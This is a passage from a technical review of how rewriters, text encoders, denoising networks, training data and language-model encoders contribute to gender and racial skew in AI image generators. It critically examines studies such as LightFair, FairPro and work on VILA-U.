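The calculation also assumes that Spennemann labelled the people in the pictures correctly, and that DALL·E 3's responses to prompts without cues indicate what it would have drawn for the other prompts if ChatGPT had removed their cues. The counts can't confirm the second assumption because ChatGPT chose which prompts received cues, so they weren't randomly assigned.

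An experiment could measure how much each stage contributes. Pearl notes that measuring natural effects would mean testing the same patients with and without treatment, which is rarely possible. Running software under both conditions is often easy. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) reports such a test on a language model. Replacing "nurse" with "man" in a sentence raised the ratio of the probability of "he" to that of "she" from 0.14 to 13.1, and the researchers could observe both results for the same sentence. They then changed individual parts of the model to see which ones carried the effect.

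### A randomised trial of DALL·E 3's rewriter

The best model for an experiment on image systems is a preregistered trial from December 2023 by researchers at Berkeley and other institutions. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, asked people to reproduce a target picture by writing at least ten prompts. They randomly assigned each person to DALL·E 2, DALL·E 3 with its usual rewriting, or DALL·E 3 with a hidden instruction to leave the prompt unchanged. The participants did not know which system they had. The analysis covers 1,893 of them. (An article by The Decoder on an early version of the work gives 1,891.)

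The researchers measured how closely each picture matched its target, not how biased it was. They used CLIP to turn both pictures into embeddings and calculated how similar the embeddings were. They averaged the scores of ten pictures per prompt so that one lucky image could not determine the result.

Compared with DALL·E 2, DALL·E 3 improved the score by 0.0164 when instructed not to rewrite prompts, but by only 0.0069 with its usual rewriting, so rewriting removed 58% of the gain. When the researchers read some of the rewritten prompts, they found that GPT-4 had often added unnecessary details or subtly changed the meaning, which is unhelpful to someone trying to copy a particular picture.

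GPT-4 still changed 59% of the prompts it was told not to rewrite. On a scale where 100 means identical text, the average similarity between the original and final prompts was 77 with the instruction and 44 without it. The comparison therefore measures the effect of asking GPT-4 not to rewrite, which is probably smaller than the effect of switching rewriting off. Researchers call this an intent-to-treat comparison. It keeps the benefit of random assignment, which they would lose if they analyzed only the prompts that GPT-4 left unchanged.

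Jahani and colleagues also ran a complete swap test, but with human prompt writers instead of rewriters. They submitted the prompts people had written for DALL·E 2, and those written for DALL·E 3 with the instruction, to both systems. They did all this in the same period, so later changes to the models could not explain the differences. The table shows the gain in similarity over DALL·E 2 with its own users' prompts.

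| | DALL·E 2 | DALL·E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts written for DALL·E 2 | 0 | +0.0084 |
| Prompts written for DALL·E 3 | +0.0020 | +0.0164 |

The researchers attributed 51% of the improvement to the better model and 49% to better prompts by changing the model first. If they had changed the prompts first, the split would have been 88% for the model and 12% for the prompts. The Shapley value, which averages the two orders, would give 70% and 30%. These alternative figures are uncertain because they depend on a difference of 0.0020, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

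The order is well justified because people adapted their prompts to the pictures they saw. Nobody in the trial wrote prompts for DALL·E 3 and then used them on DALL·E 2. But the near-even split reflects that sequence and is not a fixed property of the model and the prompts.

### Adapting the trial to measure bias

A trial of bias would need different requests, because people copying a photograph of a woman with a shopping basket will usually mention the woman, which leaves no gender for the system to fill in. Participants could instead ask for pictures of a librarian or a surgeon, and the researchers could randomly choose which requests the rewriter changes. They would save every rewritten prompt and submit the exact text to several image generators.

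Those generators must not rewrite the text again. Peinl used only open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because many models available only through an API have a built-in rewriter. Even so, a few of his prompts exceeded CLIP's limit of 77 tokens, so the image generators cut off the end. Researchers would have to check for this, since words describing gender near the end of a long prompt could be cut before they reached the denoising network.

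Randomly switching the rewriter on and off measures its total effect but doesn't show which words caused it. To find out, the researchers could randomly remove or add single words such as "blazer". They could also imitate a neutral generator by adding "a man" or "a woman" at random to prompts that specify neither. This would make the neutral generator in the swap test less hypothetical, but it couldn't show whether the blazer acts as a male cue, because a generator that follows the prompt "a woman in a blazer" will draw a woman regardless of the blazer.

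Within each generator, the researchers should use the same random seeds for the original and changed prompts, so that both start from the same noise. They would also need many different rewritten prompts, because ten pictures made from one prompt share all of its cues and provide less evidence about the rewriter than ten pictures made from ten prompts.

The trial would have to be large to detect small effects. If about 73% of the pictures show men, researchers would need roughly 6,000 independent pictures with the rewriter and 6,000 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 2.3 percentage points. Spennemann had 680 in total. Detecting an effect as large as the 22 points estimated for DALL·E 3 would take far fewer pictures.

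### Correcting the labels

Nobody would want to label so many pictures by hand, so the researchers would need a classifier and a correction for its mistakes. Let *a* be the share of women that the classifier labels as women and *b* the share of men that it labels as women. Then

true share of women = (measured share − *b*) / (*a* − *b*)

For the classifier in the earlier example, which measured 46% women in a balanced set, this gives (0.46 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.50.

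Even a very good classifier may need this correction. Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, tested one with an average accuracy of 98.7% on pictures from Stable Diffusion. For one prompt, the classifier put the share of women at 20.3%, while hand labelling gave 18.6%, a relative error of 9%. Their correction brought the estimate to 18.7%. Most of the people in these pictures were men, so mislabelling even a small share of them noticeably raised the count of women.

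In a swap test, error rates that are the same for every system shrink all differences to *a* − *b* times their real size. With the classifier from the earlier example, a real difference of 10 points would appear as 8.8. Error rates that differ between image generators are more serious, because they can create a difference where none exists. If the same classifier recognised 98% of the women drawn by a second generator, it would measure 50% women for that generator and 46% for the first, even though both drew equal numbers of women and men.

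*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) applies the same formula to language models that grade answers. It warns that reusing one set of error rates assumes they are the same for every system being graded, and that the correction becomes unstable when *a* − *b* is small. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a confidence interval, because researchers usually have to estimate the error rates from a limited number of hand-labelled examples.

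Researchers should therefore hand-label a sample from every combination of rewriter and image generator. In *EquiSteer* (2026), for example, two people labelled 600 pictures, 100 from each experimental condition, without knowing which method had produced a picture or how the classifier, GPT-4o, had labelled it. The researchers used these labels to check GPT-4o, which labelled about 1,600 pictures per condition.

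## Inside the image generator: text encoder, denoising network and training data

Spennemann concluded that DALL·E 3, not ChatGPT, introduced most of the surplus of men in his images of librarians and curators. But an image generator has its own language component, the text encoder. The skew could come from how the encoder represents the word "curator", or from how the denoising network turns that representation into an image.

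Outsiders can't inspect the parts of DALL·E 3, so researchers have mostly studied Stable Diffusion, whose parts anyone can download and change one at a time. In version 1.5, the text encoder has 123 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and the denoising network has 860 million. Newer generators often use a full language model as the text encoder, so findings from Stable Diffusion may not apply to them.

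### How a caption steers a picture

CLIP, the text encoder in Stable Diffusion, is half of a larger model that OpenAI released in 2021. The full model has one encoder for text and another for pictures. In training, it receives a batch of pictures with their captions and turns each picture and each caption into an embedding. The training procedure then adjusts both encoders so that a picture's embedding points in nearly the same direction as that of its own caption, and away from those of the other captions. The usual measure of agreement is the cosine similarity of two embeddings *a* and *b*:

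cos(*a*, *b*) = *a* · *b* / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

It equals 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

This procedure reinforces any pattern that helps match captions with pictures. If most pictures with "nurse" in the caption show women, placing "nurse" close to pictures of women improves the matching, so the word's embedding becomes associated with women even though the English word doesn't specify a gender.

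Stable Diffusion uses only CLIP's text encoder. At each denoising step, cross-attention layers in the denoising network compare every region of the unfinished picture with every token of the prompt, and draw most on the tokens that fit the region best. The prompt's embedding therefore affects every step, but the resulting face also depends on what that network learned from its own training pictures.

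### Measuring which way an embedding leans

*LightFair* (2025) is the most detailed attempt to follow gender bias from the encoder into the picture. The researchers first had Stable Diffusion draw male and female versions of each occupation, using prompts such as "Photo portrait of a female doctor". They averaged the CLIP embeddings of the pictures to get a male centre and a female centre. They then measured how much closer the prompt without a gender was to one centre than to the other:

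*D* = | cos(text, male centre) − cos(text, female centre) |

"CEO" was closer to the pictures of men and "nurse" to the pictures of women. The researchers also generated 500 pictures for each of 80 occupations without stating a gender in the prompt. Occupations with a larger *D* tended to have a more uneven split between men and women in their pictures.

Both quantities are absolute values, so the comparison can't show whether the embedding and the pictures lean toward the same gender. An embedding closer to women would count as agreeing with pictures that mostly show men. Wang and Specia (2024), in *MoESD*, had used a measure that keeps the direction and needs only text embeddings. It matched the majority gender in Stable Diffusion's pictures for 79% of occupations. That figure probably makes the measure look somewhat better than it is, since they tuned it on the same statistics, and a rule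 that always guessed "male" might also do well if most occupations skew male.

*D* isn't a clean measurement of the encoder either, because the male and female centres come from pictures that the denoising network drew.

*LightFair* compares the text encoder with the denoising network using six occupations and two more distances. *D*_Text measures, for example, how much closer the text "doctor" is to "male doctor" than to "female doctor". *D*_Image measures the same difference using the average embeddings of the pictures generated from those texts. The imbalance was larger among the pictures, and the paper concludes that the text encoder introduces bias and the denoising network amplifies it.

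That conclusion holds only if the two distances share a scale, and there is good reason to doubt that they do. An earlier study, *Stable Diffusion Exposed* (Wu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2023), took captions about a "person", wrote versions about a "woman" and a "man", and generated pictures of all three from the same noise. At every stage, the neutral version was closer to the masculine one than to the feminine one. The table shows the difference between the two cosine similarities for one set of captions.

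| What they compared | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Text embeddings | 0.022 | 0.002 |
| Output of the denoising network | 0.028 | 0.023 |
| Finished pictures, measured with CLIP | 0.014 | 0.020 |
| Finished pictures, measured with DINO | 0.033 | 0.036 |

DINO is an image model trained on pictures without captions. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the gap between text and finished picture grows by half if the analyst measures the pictures with DINO, but shrinks by a third if the analyst measures the same pictures with CLIP.

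The two versions of Stable Diffusion also have different text encoders. The gap in the encoded text is eleven times smaller in 2.0 than in 1.4, but the two gaps are nearly equal after denoising. The denoising network in 2.0 may amplify the bias more than tenfold. Alternatively, the 2.0 encoder may give all such prompts similar encodings, since even the neutral and feminine texts have a similarity of 0.980, and the denoising network may have learned to respond to smaller differences.

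*LightFair* uses CLIP for both texts and pictures, which avoids some of this problem. But the similarity between two short prompts that differ by one word still may not be comparable with the similarity between averages of many pictures. There is also no obvious standard for "no amplification". Each portrait has to show a man or a woman, and nobody has established what share of men a gap of 0.002 should produce.

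The paper also argues that the denoising network shows little bias when the prompt states the attribute. This is true of gender. In tests reported in *Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew the wrong gender less than 1% of the time. But a prompt for "a female doctor" already specifies the gender, so the tests don't show which gender the network draws by default. In Spennemann's audit, DALL·E 3 also followed nearly every stated gender, yet it drew mostly men when the prompt had no gender cue.

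### Changing only the text encoder

Researchers can avoid the problem of scale by changing one part of the generator and counting the men and women in its pictures before and after. *LightFair* fine-tuned the text encoder and left the denoising network unchanged, mainly to make each occupation's embedding equally similar to the male and female centres. Further terms in the training objective kept the embedding close to the occupation's original meaning and evened out the quality of the pictures.

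The table shows the difference between the shares of men and women, where 0 means an even split and 1 means only one gender appears.

| Prompts | Model | Original encoder | Tuned encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six occupations, fixed template | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Six occupations, fixed template | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 30 captions from a training dataset | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
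| Two people in one picture | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| Two people in one picture | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.65 | 0.54 |

A score of 0.73 means a split of about 86 to 14, and 0.30 means 65 to 35. Only the encoder changed, so it must have caused the improvement. The effect was much weaker on ordinary captions than on the template, so the tuning worked better for some phrasings than others.

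The timing of the switch between encoders also mattered. The researchers used the original encoder for the first quarter of the denoising steps, when the picture is little more than a blurred outline, and the tuned one after that. When they switched much later, the pictures were about as skewed as before, because features such as hair and facial shape had already formed.

None of this shows that the skew began in the encoder. If an encoder with no gender lean were attached to a denoising network that draws 80% men by default, shifting the embedding towards "woman" could still bring the pictures to an even split. *LightFair* may partly correct for skew in the denoising network this way, because its training repeatedly generates pictures with the complete model and uses them to adjust the embeddings.

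The paper does include a theorem that equal distances lead to equal shares of men and women. Its proof treats the probability of each gender as a function of distance alone. With *d*ₘ and *d*_w as the distances from the prompt's embedding to the male and female versions of the occupation, and ρ as a constant, this amounts to

log [ P(man) / P(woman) ] = (*d*_w² − *d*ₘ²) / 2ρ²

If the denoising network had a default of its own, the right-hand side would need another term, *b*. The theorem in effect sets *b* to zero, which is the point in dispute. The 0.30 that remained after tuning may be a sign of such a default, because a perfectly balanced generator would score only about 0.08 by chance with 100 pictures per prompt. But it may also have remained because the tuning did not make the distances exactly equal.

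SAE Debias, a method by Wu, Wang and colleagues, also changes only the encoder's output, but it had far less effect. They fed 257,478 short biographies into the text encoder and used the resulting embeddings to train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks an embedding into many features, only a few of which are active at once. For each profession, they subtracted the average features of the women's biographies from those of the men's to get a gender direction, then shifted the job title's embedding slightly in the opposite direction.

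The score was the share of a profession's pictures that showed the more common gender, averaged over 83 professions. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, it fell from 85.2% to 83.5%. With ten pictures per profession, a drop that small could be chance. Even a perfectly balanced generator would score about 62%, because ten pictures seldom split five and five. Stable Diffusion XL improved more, by over six points.

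One weakness may be the formula, which moves every profession away from the male average. That should help with plumbers but could make pictures of nurses even more female. The weak result is therefore poor evidence that the encoder doesn't matter.

### Changing only the denoising network

Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked on the other part. Their method, DiffLens, has three steps:

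1. A sparse autoencoder breaks the activity in the middle layer of the denoising network into separate features.
2. A small classifier estimates from these features which gender is emerging, and the method calculates how much each feature contributes to that estimate.
3. The researchers strengthen or weaken the features with the largest contributions while the network draws.

Some of the features are ones a viewer would recognise, such as short hair or a moustache. One produced faces turned to the side and was linked with both age and gender, because the model often drew older men that way.

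Shi and colleagues measured skew as the straight-line distance between the actual shares and equal shares. Across four occupations on Stable Diffusion, gender skew fell from 0.564 to 0.046, roughly equivalent to a shift from 90:10 to 53:47. Age skew fell from 0.752 to 0.049, but race skew fell only from 0.558 to 0.401. They acknowledge that some racial features are hard to isolate.

They also tested P2, a face generator that takes no text. It generated about three men for every seven women, and editing its features made the split almost exactly even. This is the clearest evidence that a denoising network can be skewed without a text encoder. But P2 was trained on photographs of celebrities and doesn't represent occupations, so the result doesn't show how much of Stable Diffusion's skew arises independently of its text encoder.

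The DiffLens result for Stable Diffusion has the same limitation as *LightFair*'s. Information from the prompt enters the denoising network before the middle layer. If the encoder associates "CEO" with men, the "male" features in that layer will already be active, and weakening them will undo the encoder's bias as well as the network's own.

Wang and Specia found gender bias in the text encoder but put their correction in the denoising network. They froze the encoder because they feared that changing it would damage the rest of what it had learned. They then trained two small sets of added parameters, one on pictures of men and the other on pictures of women. When an embedding leaned male, the system gave half the weight to the female set, 10% to the male set and the rest to the original network.

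How well such corrections work doesn't show where the bias comes from either. *LightFair* compared 16 methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5, which had a gender gap of 0.73 before correction. MIST, which edits the cross-attention layers of the denoising network, and ITI-GEN, which learns new embeddings for the prompt, both reduced the gap to 0.39.

### A biased encoder with balanced pictures

The next step would normally be to swap encoders and denoising networks between generators, but this often fails because a denoising network is trained to use the embeddings of one particular encoder. *LightFair* reports that Stable Diffusion often produced meaningless noise when fitted with versions of CLIP whose text and image halves had been tuned together. Rewriters and generators are much easier to recombine, because any generator accepts prompts in English.

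The alternative is to train a new model under controlled conditions, as Kuchlous, Li and Wang (2024) did in *Bias Begets Bias* for three kinds of prompt, "nurse", "philosopher" and "person". They balanced the training pictures by gender but used biased text embeddings, in which "nurse" was closer to "woman", "philosopher" was closer to "man" and "person" was about halfway between them. The trained model drew mostly women for "nurse", mostly men for "philosopher" and a roughly even mix of men and women for "person".

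That result is the best evidence that biased embeddings can create a skew by themselves, because unbalanced pictures can't explain it, but it comes from a small demonstration. A network that had learned its training pictures perfectly would have drawn equal numbers of men and women for every prompt, whatever the embeddings, so the skew must also depend on how imperfectly the network learned. A larger model with more training might show less of it. The opposite experiment, with neutral embeddings and unbalanced pictures, would show how much skew the pictures alone can create.

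Kuchlous and colleagues also proved a theorem about why embeddings matter. Suppose there is a limit *L* on how quickly the denoising network's output can change as the embedding changes, and let *T* be the length of the denoising process. If

‖*e*(nurse) − *e*(woman nurse)‖ ≤ ε / (*L*√*T*)

then the distributions of pictures for the two prompts differ by at most ε. The measure of difference is the earlier formula for skew, applied to whole pictures instead of groups of people. With ε = 0.05, a generator that always draws women for "woman nurse" must draw at least 95% women for "nurse".

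They concede that the embeddings would have to be extremely close for the theorem to apply, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't predict the skew of a real system. Although the theorem guarantees a skew when embeddings are very close together, the output can still be skewed when they are well separated.

### How much the training data explains

The encoder and the denoising network both learned from captioned pictures, so a skew in either may come from that data. Girrbach and colleagues looked for its origin in LAION-400M, where they labeled nearly 200 million depictions of people. About 42% were men and 35% were women, and the gender of the rest was mixed or unclear. Captions with crime-related words accompanied men 57% more often than expected from their overall share, and people who looked Middle Eastern 206% more often than expected from theirs.

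To see whether such patterns reappear in the models, they used lists of thousands of words for people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner". For each word, they took the training pictures that had it in the caption and showed only men or only women, and calculated the share with women. They then measured how the models treated the same word. For Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4, they generated 100 pictures per word and counted the women. For CLIP, they used

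*d* = [ mean cos(word, pictures of women) − mean cos(word, pictures of men) ] / standard deviation

which is positive when the word is closer to pictures of women.

A straight line fitted to the results had an R² of 0.64 for Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 0.63 for 1.4. For CLIP, it was between 0.57 and 0.71, depending on the pictures of men and women used in the test. The paper's 60–70% figure comes from these values.

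R² is the proportion of the variation between words that the line accounts for, so these values don't mean that 60–70% of the skew comes from the data. Suppose the training pictures show 20%, 30% and 40% women for three occupations, and the model draws 0%, 10% and 20%. The line fits perfectly and R² is 1, although the share of women is 20 percentage points lower in the model's images for every occupation. A high R² is therefore compatible with the amplification that Seshadri and colleagues measured. It shows that words whose training pictures have a higher share of men also tend to be the ones for which the model draws a higher share of men.

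The 30–40% that the line leaves unexplained can't all be attributed to the models. Some of it is probably noise from labelling and sampling, and some may come from indirect associations, such as when a word seldom appears with women but often appears alongside words that do. The Stable Diffusion models were trained on parts of LAION-5B, a larger collection, so LAION-400M is only a stand-in for their training data. Many LAION-400M captions also state a gender, whereas the prompts don't.

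The analysis can't show how much of the skew comes from the text encoder and how much from the denoising network. The CLIP models in the study were trained on LAION-400M, but the text encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.4 is OpenAI's original CLIP, whose training images are not public. If those images show nurses and mechanics much as LAION does, both parts of the generator would have learned the same associations separately, and the correlation would look the same whichever part had the larger effect. Separating their effects would require retraining each one on rebalanced images while leaving the other unchanged.

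Girrbach and colleagues got no clear result for race. They identified about four times as many white people as members of the next largest group, and most of the words appeared too rarely with people of other races for a reliable estimate.

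## When the language model is part of the image model

Some newer image generators use a full language model as their text encoder. Qwen-Image uses Qwen2.5-VL, which can also answer questions about pictures, and SANA 1.5 uses Gemma 2. Such an encoder produces an embedding rather than a rewritten prompt that researchers could read, so they have to look for bias less directly.

Park and colleagues tested whether the default system prompts of such models add stereotypes. Qwen-Image's system prompt is an instruction to describe the colours, shapes, sizes and positions of objects. SANA's is an instruction to write an "Enhanced prompt", with examples, one of which turns a sleeping cat into a fluffy white cat on a sunny windowsill. None of the four system prompts they reprint mentions gender or ethnicity. If these instructions add a stereotype, it must come from how the language model responds to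 them.

### Eight models compared

The benchmark starts from 256 occupations and describes each one at four levels of detail, for a total of 1,024 prompts:

- the occupation alone, such as "a botanist"
- the occupation with one demographic trait, such as "young botanist"
- the same with an activity, such as talking with friends
- a long description that the language model Qwen2.5 wrote from the occupation alone

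The researchers made ten pictures per prompt with each of eight models. Four of the models use a language model as the encoder (SANA 1.5, Qwen-Image, FLUX.2 and OmniGen2), and four use older encoders (two versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 and two of FLUX.1). For gender, age, ethnicity and appearance, they then measured the distance from equal shares:

score = √[ Σ (*pᵢ* − 1/*K*)² / (1 − 1/*K*) ]

Here *pᵢ* is the share of pictures showing group *i* and *K* is the number of groups. The score is 0 for equal shares and 1 if every picture shows the same group. It leaves out any trait the prompt specified, so gender doesn't count for "a female civil engineer".

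The models with language-model encoders had higher average scores at all four levels and matched the prompts more closely. Park and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between following the text and avoiding bias.

The scores are high partly because of how the scale works. With only ten pictures per prompt, even a perfectly balanced generator would score about 0.3 by chance. Park and colleagues also used three gender categories, so a model that drew equal numbers of men and women and nobody else would score 0.5. Their age groups seem to run from babies to the elderly. If so, a model that draws only adult accountants gets the worst possible score for age.

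These problems affect both families of models, but the gap between the families also depends on how the researchers labelled the pictures. The main results use Llama 3.2 as the judge. The three checks in the table cover only two of the four models with language-model encoders.

| Check | Average of the four older designs | Highest of the four | SANA 1.5 | Qwen-Image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3 as judge | 0.824 | 0.842 | 0.862 | 0.867 |
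| GPT-4o as judge | 0.812 | 0.886 | 0.859 | 0.897 |
| Adult age groups only | 0.683 | 0.699 | 0.685 | 0.728 |

Qwen-Image scored highest in every row. But SANA scored lower than one of the older designs when GPT-4o was the judge, and close to the older designs' average when the age groups covered only adults.

Even if the gap were stable, the encoder might not be its cause, because the models also differ in size, training data and the network that draws the picture. FLUX.1 and FLUX.2 come from the same company, but they also differ in more than the encoder. A controlled comparison would involve training the same drawing network twice on the same pictures, once with each type of encoder.

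Scores also rose as prompts became more detailed. When InternVL3 labelled the pictures, adding one trait to the occupation raised the ethnicity score by about 0.1 in both SANA and Qwen-Image, while the age score fell slightly. The prompt "a female civil engineer", for example, often produced a white woman with blonde hair.

Results for the longest prompts are harder to interpret because Qwen2.5 often added a gender or an age. It described the credit analyst as a woman in her late twenties and the agricultural scientist as a middle-aged man. All ten pictures of an occupation share one description, so if the scoring counted the traits Qwen2.5 added, gender would score close to 1 for these occupations even if Qwen2.5 had described as many women as men overall.

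### What the system prompt does to the embedding

To look inside the encoder, Park and colleagues averaged the embeddings of six male words, such as "man" and "his", and did the same for six female words. For each occupation *o*, they calculated

*B*(*o*) = cos(male average, *o*) − cos(female average, *o*)

A positive value means that the embedding is closer to the male words. Removing the system prompt brought the values closer to zero, shrinking the average gap from 0.030 to 0.013. The average similarity to the male words fell from 0.712 to 0.705, while the average similarity to the female words rose from 0.682 to 0.692.

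The system prompt therefore changes the embedding. But, as with CLIP, nobody knows how many more men would appear in the images with a gap of 0.030 than with a gap of 0.013.

The researchers also had the language model generate text from the same input, a step they call decoding. When given a neutral request for a picture of someone in a particular occupation, Gemma 2 often produced text with gendered words. It used far fewer gendered words when the researchers removed the system prompt.

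SANA does not generate images from the decoded text, and Park and colleagues describe decoding as a diagnostic probe, not a record of what the image generator received. Removing SANA's system prompt also removes the instruction to give a detailed visual description, so Gemma may not describe a person at all. Its answer could therefore contain fewer gendered words even if the embedding carries just as much information about gender.

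They then compared the decoded text with the pictures and found that the demographic traits agreed 64% of the time. They take this as a sign that bias can arise in the language model and carry over into the picture, but they don't report how much agreement to expect by chance. Suppose the text describes a man for 70% of occupations, the pictures show a man for 85%, and the two are unrelated. They will still agree in

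0.70 × 0.85 + 0.30 × 0.15 = 64%

of cases. The real chance level may be lower, because the 64% seems to cover several traits, some with many categories. It could also be higher if nearly everyone in both the text and the pictures is white. A measure that subtracts chance agreement, like the one Ito and Grimes used for their coders, would help.

Agreement well above chance could also arise if the language model and the drawing network had learned the same stereotypes separately, one from text and the other from pictures. They would then agree about nurses and mechanics even if the embedding carried no information about gender.

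### Removing the system prompt

Park and colleagues also regenerated the pictures without the system prompt, a more direct test because it changes one input and measures the result. The average score fell by about 1% in both models, from 0.902 to 0.890 in Qwen-Image and from 0.876 to 0.867 in SANA.

The effect on gender was inconsistent. In SANA, the gender score rose from 0.906 to 0.916 without the system prompt, although the decoded text contained fewer gendered words. On TIBET, an older set of test prompts, the gender score fell by about 0.03 in both models, but the age score rose and the averages barely changed. Park and colleagues ran each condition once, with fixed seeds, and reported no margin of error, so some of these differences may be noise.

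The default system prompts therefore seem to be a minor source of skew. Their effect is also too small to explain most of the gap between the two families of models, which was 0.04 with InternVL3 as the judge and 0.07 with GPT-4o. The language model itself may still be a source of skew, because its embedding of "nurse" may lean towards women even without any instructions. The test may also slightly overestimate or underestimate the effect of the prompts, since a drawing network trained on embeddings made with a system prompt may respond differently to embeddings made without one.

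### FairPro, and a fairness instruction that backfired

Although the default system prompts add little skew, a different system prompt can remove much of the skew in the images. FairPro, Park and colleagues' method, gives the language model the user's request and asks it to identify stereotypes that might appear. The language model then writes a new system prompt for that request, which the generator uses instead of the default. The drawing network stays the same. The new prompt is meant to vary only what the user left open, so a "male art teacher" should remain male, but his ethnicity can vary. Writing the prompt takes about 1.6 seconds, compared with 35 seconds to draw a picture in Qwen-Image and 7 in SANA.

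FairPro lowered the average score to 0.844 in Qwen-Image and 0.790 in SANA. For gender in Qwen-Image, the score fell from 0.925 to 0.816, roughly a change from a 95:5 split to an 87:13 split. The pictures were still far from balanced, and the age score hardly changed. In the check that used only adult age groups, Qwen-Image's score went from 0.728 to 0.727.

The researchers also tested simpler instructions on the prompts that name only an occupation.

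| System prompt | Qwen-Image | SANA 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.859 | 0.857 |
| None | 0.845 | 0.847 |
| Fixed fairness instruction | 0.880 | 0.872 |
| Written after considering likely biases, without the user's request | 0.849 | 0.842 |
| Written for the request, without step-by-step reasoning | 0.823 | 0.816 |
| FairPro | 0.804 | 0.746 |

The fixed fairness instruction made both models more skewed, though Park and colleagues mention the increase only for SANA. They conclude that such instructions need to fit the request, which is consistent with the rest of the table, but they did not test why the fixed instruction increased the skew.

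One possible reason is that a chained pipeline can describe a woman for one picture and a man for the next, whereas here all ten pictures of an occupation apparently share one embedding. An instruction to be diverse can only move that embedding, not make the model alternate, and it may move it towards one kind of person that captions tend to call "diverse". The pictures would then look less like the old stereotype but would still resemble each other just as much. The published scores can't confirm this because they measure how uneven the mix is, not which groups gained.

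FairPro has the same limitation, but it may do better because an instruction written for "nurse" can weaken a specific association. It also made SANA's pictures match their prompts less closely, lowering their CLIP similarity from 0.275 to 0.262, the lowest of all the versions tested. Both models scored almost the same as before on GenEval, which tests whether pictures contain the right objects in the right arrangement.

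Park and colleagues also tried rewriting the user's request while keeping the default system prompt. The score fell slightly in Qwen-Image, to 0.850, and rose slightly in SANA, to 0.862. This is weak evidence against rewriting in general. One of their rewrites changed "a doctor" to "a healthcare professional in diverse settings", which names no visible trait. In Peinl's experiment, the more successful rewriters described visible traits and could write a new prompt for each picture.

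FairPro's success does not show where the skew originated either, because a better system prompt, like the adjusted encoder in *LightFair*, may be compensating for a drawing network that has learned to favour one group.

### Looking for the source in a unified model

In a unified model, the language model does even more of the work. VILA-U, one of the first such models with published training code, has two main parts. The image tokenizer converts pictures into sequences of tokens, much as text consists of words and parts of words. It contains a vision encoder, which turns a picture into tokens, and a decoder, which turns tokens back into a picture. The other part is a language model that predicts the next token, whether that token belongs to a sentence or to a picture:

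P(*zₜ* | *x*, *z*₁, …, *zₜ*₋₁)

Here *x* is the request and *zₜ* is the next image token. Once the language model has produced all the tokens, the decoder turns them into an image.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Fairness of Unified Multimodal Large Language Model for Image Generation*, tested six unified models on 50 occupations, with 160 pictures per occupation. The difference between the shares of men and women averaged 0.83 to 0.90, compared with 0.67 for Stable Diffusion. VILA-U's average of 0.89 is equivalent to a split of about 94 to 6.

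VILA-U's race score of 0.48 looks moderate by comparison but is close to the maximum. The score is the average difference between every pair of groups. With four races, a model that drew only white people would score 0.5, because just three of the six pairs would differ. (One score in the paper's results is 0.51, which the published formula does not allow.)

To find the source of VILA-U's bias, Liu and colleagues first examined its vision encoder. They ran a balanced set of real photographs through it and trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier, to tell men from women from the resulting embeddings alone. They report that the probe was highly accurate but give no figure. They also found that when a prompt stated a demographic trait, as in "Asian professor", VILA-U nearly always depicted it. They concluded that the encoder and decoder preserve demographic traits and are unlikely to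 cause the bias.

The probe shows that the embeddings contain information about gender, but not that the tokenizer is neutral. VILA-U also doesn't need the vision encoder to generate an image from text, since only the decoder handles the finished tokens. The probe therefore wouldn't detect a decoder that turned ambiguous tokens into images of men. Liu and colleagues could have checked for this by encoding the balanced photographs, decoding them and counting the men and women in the results.

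Their second test compared the image tokens from a neutral prompt, such as "a photo of a firefighter", with those from "a photo of a male firefighter" and "a photo of a female firefighter". They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and reaches its maximum, log 2, when they don't overlap. The neutral tokens were closer to those for the gender the model usually drew. They concluded that the bias comes mainly from the language model.

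There is a problem with the formula in the paper. It estimates each distribution by counting complete token sequences:

*p̂*(*z* | *x*) = (1/*M*) Σ δ(*zᵢ*)

Each *zᵢ* is the full token sequence for one of *M* pictures. Because a picture takes hundreds of tokens, two pictures would almost never have the same sequence. The neutral prompt would then share no sequences with either gendered prompt, and both divergences would equal log 2. Liu and colleagues must have done something else to find a difference, and their description of the formula suggests that they counted individual tokens. That would work, but it ignores where each token appears and mixes faces with clothing and backgrounds. They report no divergence values, so readers can't judge how large the difference was.

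Even with a sound measure, the result would be almost inevitable. If most generated pictures of firefighters show men and the decoder draws what the tokens encode, the tokens from the neutral prompt must resemble those for male firefighters. The test supports only the narrower conclusion that the gender was already settled when the decoder received the tokens.

### What "the language model" covers

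Liu and colleagues' conclusion and Spennemann's seem to conflict because "language model" means something different in each case. Spennemann blamed DALL·E 3 and not ChatGPT, which only wrote a description. In VILA-U, the language model reads the request and also determines, token by token, what the face will look like. It does the work of the rewriter, the text encoder and most of the denoising network.

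Attributing the bias to VILA-U's language model therefore rules out little more than the image tokenizer. The bias could come from text, if the model read "he" more often than "she" in sentences about firefighters, or equally from pictures, if most firefighters in its training images were men. Both kinds of training changed the same parameters. In the abstract of the NeurIPS version of *On Fairness of Unified Multimodal Large Language Model for Image Generation*, Liu and colleagues wrote more cautiously that the language model "appears to be a primary origin" of the bias.

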